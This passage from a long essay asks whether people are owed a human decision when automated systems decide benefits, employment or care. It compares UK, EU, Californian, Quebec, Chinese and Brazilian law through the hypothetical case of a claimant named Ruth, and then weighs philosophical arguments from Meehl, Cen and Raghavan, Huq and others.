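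Under the draft guidance, Ruth may also have no right to a reviewer. The ICO does not think a system makes a decision when it simply applies a rule that a human has already set, as when a business chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. Software that stops a benefit after three absences looks rather like this, so whoever chose the limit of three would have made the decision long before Ruth fell ill. Yet the ICO also says that designing a system doesn't count as meaningful involvement, because design comes long before any decision about a real person. The two passages are hard to reconcile when the rule is simple and the consequences are severe. A court might well hold that stopping someone's income is a decision about that person, even if the software only counts absences.

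The Act requires much less human involvement from the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a "reject" button would probably take a decision out of that category even if nobody used it. Police forces may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable, so a suspect could get a human review without asking for it, and perhaps without ever knowing about it.

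Employers and public bodies still do not have the final guidance. The ICO, which became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, had scheduled it for winter 2026 in its list of guidance in development. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* also calls it forthcoming. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* says the statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

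### A human must decide

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers people who work through apps such as Uber's. According to the National Law Review, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. The worker doesn't have to request this, and a platform can't avoid the requirement by arguing that a suspension was too brief to matter, as Uber might argue under Article 22 of the GDPR.

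The directive is less clear about what the human has to do before deciding. Platforms must appoint people with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and must not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protection is useful because a reviewer who fears for her job has a good reason to accept the software's decision. But the directive doesn't specify what she must read or whom she must speak to. Reviewers who click through files in Kraków might satisfy its wording, although a court that reasoned like the Amsterdam Court of Appeal would expect more of them.

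The worker also has rights after the decision. Fisher Phillips' *New EU Platform Work Directive Impacts Freelancers and Gig Economy* advises platforms to name a human contact who can clarify the facts and reasons, and to give written reasons for restricting or closing an account. The worker can also request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, compensate her. According to the National Law Review, platforms don't owe independent contractors the written explanation, so a driver's right to one depends on her employment status.

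Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law (Parekh and Bell, *EU Platform Work Directive*). A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so a driver in a country that misses the deadline can't directly enforce its rules against a platform. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) has urged its members to resist attempts to weaken the directive as states write it into national law.

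California comes closest to making individual consideration a legal duty. Its 2024 health insurance law, SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may decide that a treatment isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, and the recommendation of the patient's own doctor. These requirements apply whether or not the patient asks.

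Even so, SB 1120 sets no minimum time for the physician to spend on a file. An insurer could give one doctor two hundred cases to clear by the evening, as Ruth's office did with its caseworker, and a patient would have trouble proving that the doctor only skimmed her file. A patient who is refused treatment can usually take the dispute to an independent medical review, where at least the reviewer doesn't work for the insurer.

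A newer California law applies a weaker version of the idea to discipline and dismissal at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the output. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the employer can't use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

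How much a review protects a worker depends on what counts as corroboration. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that reviewers must bring evidence of their own. The National Law Review describes a looser duty, under which the reviewer can use either the information underlying the output or other material, such as personnel records and interviews. Suppose Ruth had a job, and her employer's software flagged her for chronic absence while she was in hospital. Her timecards would corroborate the flag, but her personnel file might show that she was on protected leave. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* uses almost this example and concludes that the employer could not act on the output. But the reviewer in that example looked at the employee's file, and on the looser reading she could have checked only the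 timecards.

An earlier version of the bill would have required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation and compile supporting information whenever an employer used an output to assist in such a decision, according to a committee analysis published by the California Legislature. Neither summary of the final law mentions an independent investigation, and the duty to corroborate now depends on the word "primarily". An employer who calls the output one factor among several may not have to corroborate it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court addressed a similar question about criminal sentencing in State v. Loomis (2016), holding that a judge may consider a risk score but may not treat it as determinative.

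SB 947 is narrow in other ways too. A broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice* quotes his objection to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools. Under SB 947, an employee learns only after the decision that the employer relied primarily on software, though she can then ask for a description of the data it used about her. Most accounts say the law takes effect on 1 July 2027, but one National Law Review article says 1 January.

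### Oversight of the system

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It classes many systems used to decide on public benefits, credit and jobs as high-risk, and requires humans to oversee them. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

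None of this guarantees that a person will review Ruth's case. Suppose her office bought a high-risk system that predicted which claimants were no longer eligible, and had an experienced officer oversee it. The officer watches the error rates, investigates unusual patterns and can switch the system off at any time. One day the system stops Ruth's payment and four hundred others, and the figures look normal. The officer may have done her job well without ever having heard of Ruth, because she had to be able to override the output in Ruth's case but didn't have to review it.

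The AI Act does require case-by-case checks for one kind of technology. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example from their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anybody acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The drafters could have required something similar for decisions about benefits and loans, but that would have removed much of the labour saving that organisations hope for.

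Oversight can still catch problems that a caseworker would miss. The Platform Work Directive, which has both kinds of rule, requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years and share the results with workers' representatives. Such an evaluation might show that drivers in one city lose their accounts twice as often as drivers elsewhere, which someone reviewing a single driver's file could not see.

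Article 86 of the AI Act gives the individual a right only to an explanation. Ruth could also complain to her country's AI supervisory authority, which might investigate the software but would not rule on her benefit. If the software only counted to three, she would have neither right, because the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by humans.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR applies now and will continue to apply alongside those duties.

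### Review or refusal on request

California's privacy regulator has written rules for businesses that use automated decision-making technology. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, reports that the state approved them in September 2025 and that the duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care. A business must notify people before it uses the technology on them and must generally let them opt out. But it can refuse the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who considers what they submit and has the authority to overturn the decision. The business therefore largely chooses whether people can involve a human before the decision or after it.

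Some applicants may get neither, because the rules exempt certain hiring and admissions tools that work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate. The rules also don't apply to a business if a human makes the decision after analysing the output and other relevant information. They don't cover public bodies, so Ruth could not use them against a welfare office.

Ruth would do better in Quebec. Since September 2023, the province's Law 25 has required businesses and public bodies to tell people when a decision about them was based exclusively on automated processing. Ruth could ask for the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and the office would have to let her submit observations to a staff member in a position to review it. The clerk who took her call from the ward had no power to act on what she said, which is the problem Quebec's rule is meant to fix. The rule also covers small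 decisions, because it has no threshold of significance. However, it does not specify how thoroughly the staff member must reconsider the decision.

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets a person demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major impact on their rights and interests, and refuse to have such a decision made by automated means alone. If the organisation rejects the request, the person can sue. The article doesn't specify what should happen after a successful refusal. Presumably a human decides instead, but that human could look at the same three absences and reach the same conclusion.

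Brazilian law gives people a right to have solely automated decisions that affect their interests reviewed, but it doesn't require a human reviewer. Article 20 of the data protection law passed in 2018 originally let people request review by a "natural person", but an executive measure removed those words later that year. When Congress tried to restore a human reviewer in 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision, saying it would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and harm the supply of credit. A second program might restore Ruth's payment if it could take account of her discharge letter, but it would only confirm the original result if it recounted her absences.

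### The laws compared

Only California's health insurance law both requires a human to take part, even if no one asks, and lists the facts about the individual that the human must consider.

| Law | Trigger | When a human comes in | What the human must do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Afterwards, on request | Reconsider the case, including new evidence (draft guidance) | Contest the decision; complain to the regulator; sue |
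| EU Platform Work Directive | Restriction, suspension or termination of an account or contract | Before the decision | Make the decision; no list of what to consider | Review within two weeks; correction or compensation |
| California SB 1120 | Denial, delay or change of care on medical necessity | Before the decision | Consider the doctor's recommendation, medical history and individual circumstances | Independent medical review |
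| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on software | Before the decision | Corroborate the output | Employer may not use an uncorroborated output |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 86 | Use of a high-risk AI system | While the system is in use | Oversee the system, with power to override it | Explanation; complaint to the supervising authority |
| California privacy rules | Significant decision by a business without human involvement | Before, by opt-out, or afterwards, by appeal | On appeal, consider the output and what the person submits | Opt-out or appeal; complaint to the regulator |
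| Quebec Law 25 | Any decision based exclusively on automated processing | Afterwards, on request | Receive the person's observations, with power to review | Correction of data; complaint to the regulator |
| China, Article 24 | Automated decision with a major impact | When the person refuses automation | Unspecified | Lawsuit if the organisation rejects the request |
| Brazil, Article 20 | Solely automated decision affecting a person's interests | Possibly never | Nothing; a machine may conduct the review | Review; complaint to the regulator |

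## Does considering someone as an individual take a human?

A caseworker who asks Ruth why she stayed away can learn something that the software has no field for. Many people who want a right to a human decision have this in mind, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person facing a serious decision is owed consideration of the relevant facts of their case.
2. An automated system fixes in advance which facts count.
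3. Only a human can notice and weigh a relevant fact that nobody anticipated.
4. So the person is owed a human.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends something close to the third premise. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, which he describes as the idea that each case needs to be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them.

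Ruth's hospital stay is too easy a test of this argument, because the office's rules already accept illness and one more field in the software would have dealt with it. Suppose instead that Ruth was well but missed her appointment because the office had hired a guard whom a court had ordered to keep away from her. The rules list illness, funerals and job interviews as good reasons for missing an appointment. The people who wrote them didn't think of a case like this, but hardly anyone who heard about it would stop her payment.

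### What people are owed

The first premise holds only for some decisions. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, point out that the law lets landlords ban pets on the generalisation that tenants with pets cause more damage. A tenant with an old, inactive cat has no right to make the landlord consider that particular cat.

The death penalty is at the other extreme. In Woodson v. North Carolina (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must first consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence. Two years later, in Lockett v. Ohio, it held that defendants in capital cases are entitled to individualised sentencing. In 2012 it extended this requirement to juveniles facing life in prison without parole. For many other crimes, legislatures can still set a minimum sentence that applies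 whatever the judge learns about the defendant. The legal scholar William Berry wants individualised sentencing for every felony, since a conviction can keep someone from voting or getting housing and benefits long after release.

So the premise is most secure where the harm is grave. Losing the income one lives on is much less grave than execution, but it is closer in gravity to execution than to losing a flat that doesn't allow cats.

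If a caseworker decided about the guard without comparing her case to others, a colleague at the next desk could stop another woman's payment even though she was avoiding the same man. Binns treats consistency and non-discrimination as separate dimensions of justice, and he sees fitting individual justice alongside them as a real challenge.

An older idea is easier to reconcile with consistency. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that all law is universal, but that on some matters no universal statement is correct. Legislators therefore write what is usually right, knowing it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle attributes the error to the nature of practical affairs, not to the law or the legislator. When a law doesn't fit a case, equity means correcting it to say what the legislator would have said if present. He compares this to the lead rule that builders used on Lesbos,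 which bent to the shape of the stone.

Equity in this sense requires the caseworker to ask what the people who listed illness, funerals and job interviews would have said about the guard. They would almost certainly have excused Ruth, and they would have excused the other woman too, so the caseworker can treat like cases alike and still depart from the list. But she can't excuse whomever she likes, because the people who wrote the list would not have added oversleeping, even for a charming claimant.

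Aristotle was describing a defect in rules that people write and apply. A clerk who accepts only the three listed reasons fails Ruth just as a program would.

### Facts fixed in advance

In 2022, Cen and Raghavan wrote that most data-driven rules, if not all of them, have fixed inputs and can't take in a feature absent from their training data. A judge who learns halfway through a hearing that the defendant has children to support can change her mind, but a scoring program with no input for children can't take them into account. They give the example of a computer science department that admits graduate students based only on their undergraduate subject and grades. It may turn away a qualified applicant who studied something else and then gained relevant experience at work, because nothing in its data distinguishes her from others with the same degree.

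Huq doubts that only machines have this failing. Designers can build an algorithm that takes account of all the relevant information reasonably available, and an office is free to give its software the same individual evidence it gives its staff. Human decision makers also often work from statistics alone, like the caseworker with two hundred screens, who had the same information about Ruth as the program.

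Adding fields has limits. Somebody has to think of each field, which is the original difficulty again, and a program that learns from past cases needs enough cases comparable to the new one. Cen and Raghavan imagine a health care program that makes predictions about a patient by finding similar earlier patients. If it compares people by their present age, height and weight, it will find many matches. If the designers add each person's height and weight for every year of their life, the comparison becomes more individual, but far fewer patients match, so the program has less evidence for its prediction. In the extreme case, no earlier patient matches and it has no evidence at all. Similarly, a field for hostile guards would be empty in every past file, so the program could not learn how much weight to give it.

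An office can also put a box for "other reasons" on its form. A conventional program can store what Ruth types there but can't do much with it, so the office has to ignore the box or pay someone to read it. Until recently, this limitation made the second premise close to true in practice, even if Huq was right that it was not true in principle.

### The broken leg

The best-known example of an unanticipated fact comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who compared the predictions of clinicians with those of statistical formulas in a 1954 book. A formula predicts that a certain professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Any sensible person who knew that the professor had just broken his leg would disregard the formula.

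In a later version of the example, Meehl explained that the formula left out broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared among the several hundred cases used to build and check it. The observer has probably never seen a broken leg keep a professor from the cinema either. She can still be confident that it will, because she knows that such injuries keep people from moving about and that going to the cinema involves moving about. She didn't get this knowledge from the data on cinema visits, and she can use it to judge a kind of case she has never met. Similarly, a caseworker can see why Ruth stayed away without any previous experience of hostile guards.

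But Meehl favoured formulas. He had found that they generally predicted as well as clinicians or better. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) judges that this conclusion has stood up extremely well, as has his defence of applying probabilities from groups to individuals. He accepted that people should overrule a formula for a broken leg, but in 1989 he and two colleagues concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so they make more wrong corrections than right ones.

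Any two people differ in countless ways, so a clinician who dislikes the formula's answer can nearly always find something about the patient that seems to explain why it doesn't apply. For example, the professor might have sounded tired on the telephone. This is a fact about him as an individual that the formula leaves out, but it is weak evidence of where he will be this evening. The broken leg is different because the observer can be sure of it and its effect is nearly certain. The same is true of Ruth's court order, but not of a caseworker's impression that she "sounds genuine".

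The third premise has two parts, noticing a fact and weighing it. Meehl's work helps to separate them, because he distinguished the kind of information that goes into a prediction from the way someone combines it. A formula can include a nurse's note that a patient is uncooperative, or a psychiatrist's rating of how ill he is. A human then notices the fact and the formula weighs it. This suits facts that keep recurring, because past cases show how much each one matters. It doesn't suit the guard, because no past case involves one, so somebody has to weigh that fact by asking what the attendance rule is for.

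Huq opposes the right, but he wrote in 2020 that machine learning was unsuitable for decisions with an ethical or normative component, then and for the foreseeable future. He also noted that designers have to specify a trained tool's goal fully before it can work, whereas a human can apply a rule whose aims lawmakers left partly open. He concluded that governments should keep such tools out of such decisions. He also thought a political system could allow for correction somewhere other than in the individual decision. For example, a committee could revise the list of good reasons every year after reading the complaints. Ruth still wouldn't get her money, but the change would help the next claimant who had trouble with a guard.

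### Predictions and past facts

Huq grants supporters of the right, for the sake of argument, that a human would have individual evidence and a machine only statistics. Even then, he finds no obvious objection to machine predictions. Governments already require seat belts and vaccinations based on evidence about whole populations, and he asks why such evidence should not be good enough for bail or parole decisions.

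The comparison is weaker than he suggests. A seat belt law imposes the same small burden on everyone, while refusing bail takes away one person's liberty because of how other people have behaved. Cen and Raghavan make a similar complaint about admissions programs, which in effect hold an applicant responsible for how earlier students like her performed.

Huq takes more seriously the difference between predicting something and establishing what has already happened. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time, so its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now. A friend believes the same because she walks past and sees it. If the screen had been another colour, the owner would still have believed it was blue, but the friend would not. The friend's evidence is sensitive to the truth in a way that the owner's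 is not. If both turn out to be wrong, the owner has only made an unlucky guess, while the friend may have a problem with her eyesight.

This matters when the state holds people responsible for what they have done, because a penalty deters only if it depends on conduct. If inspectors fined everyone on a train because nine in ten passengers had no ticket, nobody would have a reason to buy one. Ruth's office would do something similar if it stopped payments to everyone with three absences because it knew that nine in ten of them had no good excuse. That figure would be the same whether Ruth had stayed away to avoid the guard or had overslept.

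Huq still sees no general right to a human decision. Governments mostly use machine learning to make predictions, and the point doesn't apply to those. He considers deterrence the state's interest, so the individual has no complaint if it is lost. He also thinks it is probably wrong to assume that only humans have individual evidence.

His claim about whose interest is at stake is hard to accept. The passenger who bought a ticket has her own complaint, since she obeyed the law and it made no difference to how the inspectors treated her. But the doubt about who has individual evidence seems decisive. Ruth's copy of the court order is sensitive to the truth because she would not have it if the court had made no order, and this is so whether a clerk or a program reads it. A caseworker who assumes that people with three absences are usually making excuses is in the same position as the laptop's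 owner. Sensitivity is a reason to demand a certain kind of evidence, and a human can ignore that evidence as easily as a machine can.

Much of the criticism of prediction in criminal justice has the same limitation. Sabera argues in *Beyond "Fairness"* that risk assessment tools infringe a right to be treated as an individual, and that making them fairer or more accurate would not help. Her reason is that predictive punishment conflicts with negative retributivism, the view that the state may not punish anyone more than they deserve. But a judge who adds two years to a sentence on her own hunch that the defendant will reoffend is also punishing him for a prediction. Geddes (2022) objects in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms rest on knowledge of populations, whereas the law has traditionally evaluated the person with care. This objection applies to courts that follow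 the algorithms, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found in a review of the evidence that such tools have so far had modest or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan propose a right that doesn't mention humans. They start from the fact that every rule learned from data has exceptions, and that usually nobody can tell beforehand who they are. Accuracy is an average, so a high figure doesn't show that the rule suits a particular person. A program can also repeat its mistake wherever organisations use it. One recruiter may underrate an applicant who would impress the next, but if all the employers use the same program, it may reject her every time.

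They conclude that a decision maker should not presume that a rule fits a particular person. Before harming someone based on that rule, the decision maker must take due care to establish that the person is not an exception, and must take more care when the harm is greater. Three considerations determine whether the decision maker has done enough.

Individualisation concerns how much relevant information about the person the rule uses. Uncertainty is the doubt that remains, and it comes in two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty results from a lack of knowledge, so more information could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from events that nobody could know about when the decision is made, such as whether a student will find a good tutor after she is admitted, so no information can remove it. The third consideration, harm, sets the standard for the other two. Cen and Raghavan imagine an official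 who must decide at a child's birth whether to confine it for life, based on a prediction of whether it will commit murder. Even if the official knew everything knowable about the baby, the prediction would be too uncertain to justify the harm.

This right doesn't depend on whether the decision is correct. A careful decision can turn out to be mistaken without violating it. A sentencing program that flipped a coin would be right about some defendants, but no court should use it on any of them. The right is therefore useful where nobody can ever check the result. A defendant who is refused bail can't prove that he would have come back for his trial, but he can show that the court knew little about him and that the score it relied on was highly uncertain.

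Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure for such challenges, modelled on American employment discrimination law. The person first shows that the decision neglected harm, individualisation or uncertainty. The organisation can answer that doing better would have required significant resources or harmed others disproportionately. The person can then win by describing a better way of deciding that avoids those problems.

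They contrast this with the treatment of Eric Loomis in the Wisconsin sentencing case. The court said he could have denied or explained the information behind his risk score, although the scoring method was a trade secret. In their view, the court placed an enormous burden on him and used the tool's general accuracy to avoid asking whether it suited his case.

A machine could do much of what this right requires. Cen and Raghavan evidently think so, because they impose the duty on "a machine or machine-aided human". A program can estimate how uncertain its prediction is, and its designers can set it to do no harm when the uncertainty is too high for the stakes. Ruth's office could set its software to continue payments in every doubtful case.

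But a program calculates its uncertainty from the information it has. If it has only a record of absences, it will calculate the same uncertainty for Ruth as for someone who overslept three times. A broken leg won't increase that uncertainty if the formula has no input for injuries.

The office can partly solve this problem by estimating how often claimants have a good reason for their absences. Suppose it contacts a random sample of claimants with three absences and finds that one in ten had a good reason. Stopping every such payment would then wrong about one person in ten, though the office can't tell which one. The estimate includes reasons that nobody foresaw, so the office can allow for them without being able to list them. With that much doubt, and someone's income at stake, it should not stop a payment before finding out more. Even a simple program can send Ruth a message asking why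 she stayed away, though it can't understand her reply.

### Software that can read

If Ruth replies that the new guard is the man named in her court order, a language model can process that sentence without a field for guards. The second premise therefore no longer holds in the form that Cen and Raghavan could state it in 2022. An office still controls a good deal in advance, including what instructions the model gets and what actions it can take. If the instructions are to accept only illness, funerals and job interviews, a language model may well turn Ruth down, but so may a clerk with the same instructions.

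The third premise is also much harder to defend. Meehl's observer could judge a new kind of case because she knew a lot about the world. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text about injuries, court orders and people's reasons for avoiding each other, and a current one could very likely explain why the guard mattered. It is less clear how reliably it would pick out that fact from a long, muddled account by someone who was frightened or writing in a second language.

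An office could test this by adding one unusual fact that ought to change the decision to each of a set of ordinary files, then measuring how often its caseworkers and the model act on it. To allow for Meehl's warning about finding too many exceptions, it would also need to add striking facts that ought to change nothing. If the model made an exception for everyone with a sad story, it would fail this second test, and claimants would soon learn which stories worked.

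Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google cloud service in appeals over unemployment benefits. The system analyses the hearing transcript and the documents in evidence, then recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee reviews the recommendation and either signs or revises it. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

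This plan serves Ruth better than her own office did in one respect. She would have a hearing where she could talk about the guard in her own words, and the system would work from a transcript of what she said. But a referee can't read a transcript of any length in five minutes, let alone the documents, so the system would do most of the considering and the referee would contribute mainly her authority.

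Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, objects to such arrangements. He argues that a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no felt experience of the hardship a refusal can cause, so its reasons merely simulate engagement with a case. His argument may bear on whether a claimant is owed an answer from another person. But it doesn't show that a model would overlook the guard, since Meehl's observer needed to know how a broken leg affects people and could know that without having broken one herself.

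Pasquale's other objection comes from Australian law. In Tickner v Chapman, a minister had to consider representations from First Nations women about a site they regarded as sacred, where developers wanted to build. He relied on a summary, and the court held that this was not enough. Justice Burchett said that a minister could have help in finding out what the documents contained but had to evaluate them himself. Justice Kiefel reasoned that a minister who reads only a summary is considering someone else's view of the representations. Pasquale accepts limits to this requirement. In another Australian case, the submissions ran to more than 700 pages, and he would not require a minister to read every page, so long as the minister carefully considered the core arguments.

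The ruling requires a particular official to do her own considering, and leaves open whether a machine could have done it as well. But Justice Kiefel's point also matters a great deal in practice when a fact is unanticipated. Whoever writes a summary has to leave things out, and an odd detail that fits none of the usual headings is an obvious thing to omit. If the model's recommendation lists three absences and the lack of any illness, funeral or job interview, the referee will have no reason to wonder about a guard. She could have recognised the fact's importance at once if she had read the transcript. This arrangement is worse for Ruth than a human who reads everything. It might also be worse than a capable model with permission to act on what it finds, since everyone involved may assume that the referee will catch such things.

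The Nevada plan would also make it harder for the referee to disagree, because the department would investigate each discrepancy. According to the experts Pasquale cites, a court hearing a later challenge can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so a mistake about the facts may be very hard to undo.

A more economical design would send only the unusual claims to a human and let the model handle the rest. Binns warns that applying human judgment unevenly can itself create injustice. Under this design, the claimants who most need a human would not get one, because the model would have failed to detect their unusual circumstances and classified their claims as routine. In the ICO's case study, the manager only glanced at the "red" candidates, which had much the same effect on anyone the software had underrated.

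### What is left of the third premise

The claim that only a human can notice and weigh an unanticipated fact is too strong for software in general, but it is true of systems that work from fixed inputs, such as the program that counts Ruth's absences and the credit and risk scores that many organisations still use. Someone has to be available to hear what those inputs leave out, and for now that is usually a human. If the stakes are high enough for the first premise to hold, the argument succeeds for these systems, provided the human can learn the facts and has the power to act on them before the harm is done.

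If a system can read, the premise becomes an empirical claim that a caseworker will notice the unusual fact that decides a case more often than the model does, without inventing many more exceptions. Whether this is true could vary by office and by model, and could change within a year. Cen and Raghavan's approach to the burden of proof seems right here. The office chose the system and holds the files needed to test it, so Ruth should not have to show that it would have missed the guard. Until the office shows that its model does at least as well as a caseworker who reads the file, she has good reason to insist on such a caseworker, though no comparable reason to insist on one who has two hundred screens to clear by the evening.

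Better testing would not settle every case. Suppose there was no court order, and Ruth is afraid of the guard because of something he said to her years ago. The caseworker and the model might both understand this and still disagree about whether it excuses three absences. The people who wrote the list might have disagreed too, so asking what they would have said gives no clear answer. Somebody has to decide how flexibly to apply the rule, and the reason to give that decision to the caseworker can't be that she understands the facts better.

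## Is a human decision owed even if it is no more accurate?

Suppose the office handling Ruth's case tests its software against its caseworkers and finds that both make the same number of mistakes. The caseworkers cost more. If Ruth is still entitled to a caseworker, the reason can't depend on her getting a better result.

Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several reasons why a human decision might be owed even if it is no more accurate than a machine's. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect such reasons to matter more over time. They find it plausible that humans can still catch disastrous errors that machines miss, but they think this defence of human judgment will "wear thin" as the technology improves.

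### Dignity

Many Europeans would say that a machine's decision offends Ruth's dignity. The legal scholar Meg Leta Jones traced this idea in *The Right to a Human in the Loop* (2017), which compares how data protection law developed in Europe and the United States. European law came to include a right to a human to protect people's dignity, while American law tended to treat automation as a source of fairness and objectivity. Her history explains why Europe has the right and the United States mostly doesn't, but it doesn't show which approach was correct.

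The argument from dignity usually draws on Kant, who held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on a similar idea in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances. Huq reports that the court objected to state action that treats people as objects and deprives them of their rights. But under that law a human would have given the order to fire, and no amount of careful thought beforehand would have made it acceptable to treat the people on board this way. An objection to decisions by machines therefore needs a further argument beyond this idea of dignity.

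In *From digital rights to international human rights*, Yuval Shany, an international lawyer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, collects the justifications that lawmakers give for the right. One is the complaint that automated decisions lack empathy and replace human beings with "data shadows", a phrase the European Commission also used in 1990. On this view, the office wrongs Ruth by treating a record of three absences as if it were her.

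But an indifferent caseworker does that too. The caseworker with two hundred screens sees the same three absences and gives Ruth no more thought than the software does. If anything, her neglect is more insulting, because she could have picked up the telephone. A caseworker can at least recognise Ruth as a person, which the software never could, but that is a good reason to want a caseworker who does recognise her, not just any caseworker.

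Huq argues that a human can be worse for dignity than a machine. To keep her benefit, Ruth may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who may dislike her or people like her. Other people may also learn what she said. Software is impersonal and doesn't judge her character. If an embarrassing illness had made her miss her appointments, she might much rather type its name into a form than say it to an official in person.

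Another claimant might find the form humiliating and the conversation a relief. If dignity depends on the person in this way, it supports giving people a choice more than banning either arrangement. Huq also complains that "dignity" is too vague to settle anything by itself, and cites a 2011 survey that found five different meanings of the word in US Supreme Court opinions.

Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, is more optimistic about the right's future. He thinks it is on its way to becoming a human right, which would make it universal and irrevocable and oblige states to protect it. He bases this on whether its supporters justify it as people have justified new human rights in the past, with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. But he calls these criteria mostly descriptive. They help predict whether states will recognise the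 right, but are much less useful for deciding whether states should.

As a prediction, the claim had some support when he wrote his summary in December 2023. An African Union convention that includes the right had come into force that June, and a revised Council of Europe convention had 31 of the 38 ratifications it needed. The Council of Europe's version protects people from significant automated decisions made without considering their views. Under that treaty, Ruth's case may therefore depend largely on whether her views are considered.

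Shany (2025), in *How far can you go?*, is warier of reading the right into existing human rights treaties. The most likely place for it is the right to privacy, which interpreters have already stretched to cover police searches, reputation, air pollution and forced evictions. He fears that a right with so many parts gives people little guidance, and that the states that agreed to it never expected it to cover wholly new areas of life. He also sees little prospect of a new global treaty, so supporters may have to rely on non-binding declarations, at least for some time.

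### Taking part

Ruth might want to be present when someone decides about her, whether or not her presence changes the result. American lawyers speak of everyone's right to a day in court. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, whom Huq quotes, suggested that people need to explain and justify what they have done, and that they lose some self-worth if they can't.

Huq doubts that the law protects participation for its own sake. The obvious counterexample is a criminal defendant's constitutional right to represent herself, which she keeps even if she would do better with a lawyer. Huq explains this right as a by-product of the right to choose who speaks for you. Most defendants choose a lawyer and say little themselves, and those who represent themselves have to follow formal rules they may barely understand.

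His explanation seems strained. A defendant who dismisses a competent lawyer, knowing that it will probably hurt her case, must want something besides a better result, and the court lets her have it. But the example shows only that she may speak, and leaves open whether a human has to listen.

Huq suspects that the wish for a human listener is particular to our time, and that our children may find machines ordinary in this role. He could be right, but the office is dealing with Ruth now, and if she feels humiliated when she has to plead with a program, it won't help her much that future claimants might not.

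Huq is more cautious about the legal philosopher T.R.S. Allan's argument that the law can morally demand a citizen's allegiance only if it lets her take part as a responsible equal. He concedes in a footnote that he may not have a complete response, but he isn't persuaded that a legitimate state must involve each person in its deliberations. Few states would be legitimate if this were required, since legislatures change people's rights all the time without hearing from each of them. But the office handling Ruth's case claims that she in particular has failed to do something, which a legislature doesn't do when it cuts a benefit for everyone. As the person accused, she has the strongest claim to answer the charge.

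His stronger objection concerns other claimants. Hearings take time and money, and at some point another hearing isn't worth the resources it uses. Not everyone who asks for one will have a good case. Huq expects that wealth, information and social class will affect who appeals, and that some people who appeal will lie. A reviewer can't easily tell them from the honest ones. If she believes a liar, a benefit goes to somebody who shouldn't have it, and in a bail hearing the result may be a violent crime. Ruth may feel better for having spoken to a person, but other people may be harmed as a result.

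### Reasons and responsibility

The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas gives what I think most defenders of human judges would recognise as their central worry.

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), Tasioulas argues that the debate about AI judges has focused too much on output, such as whether decisions conform to the law, and has neglected how a court reaches them, including whether anyone can explain a decision and answer for it. He treats what would be lost as something to weigh against the gains, and doesn't conclude that software may never replace a judge.

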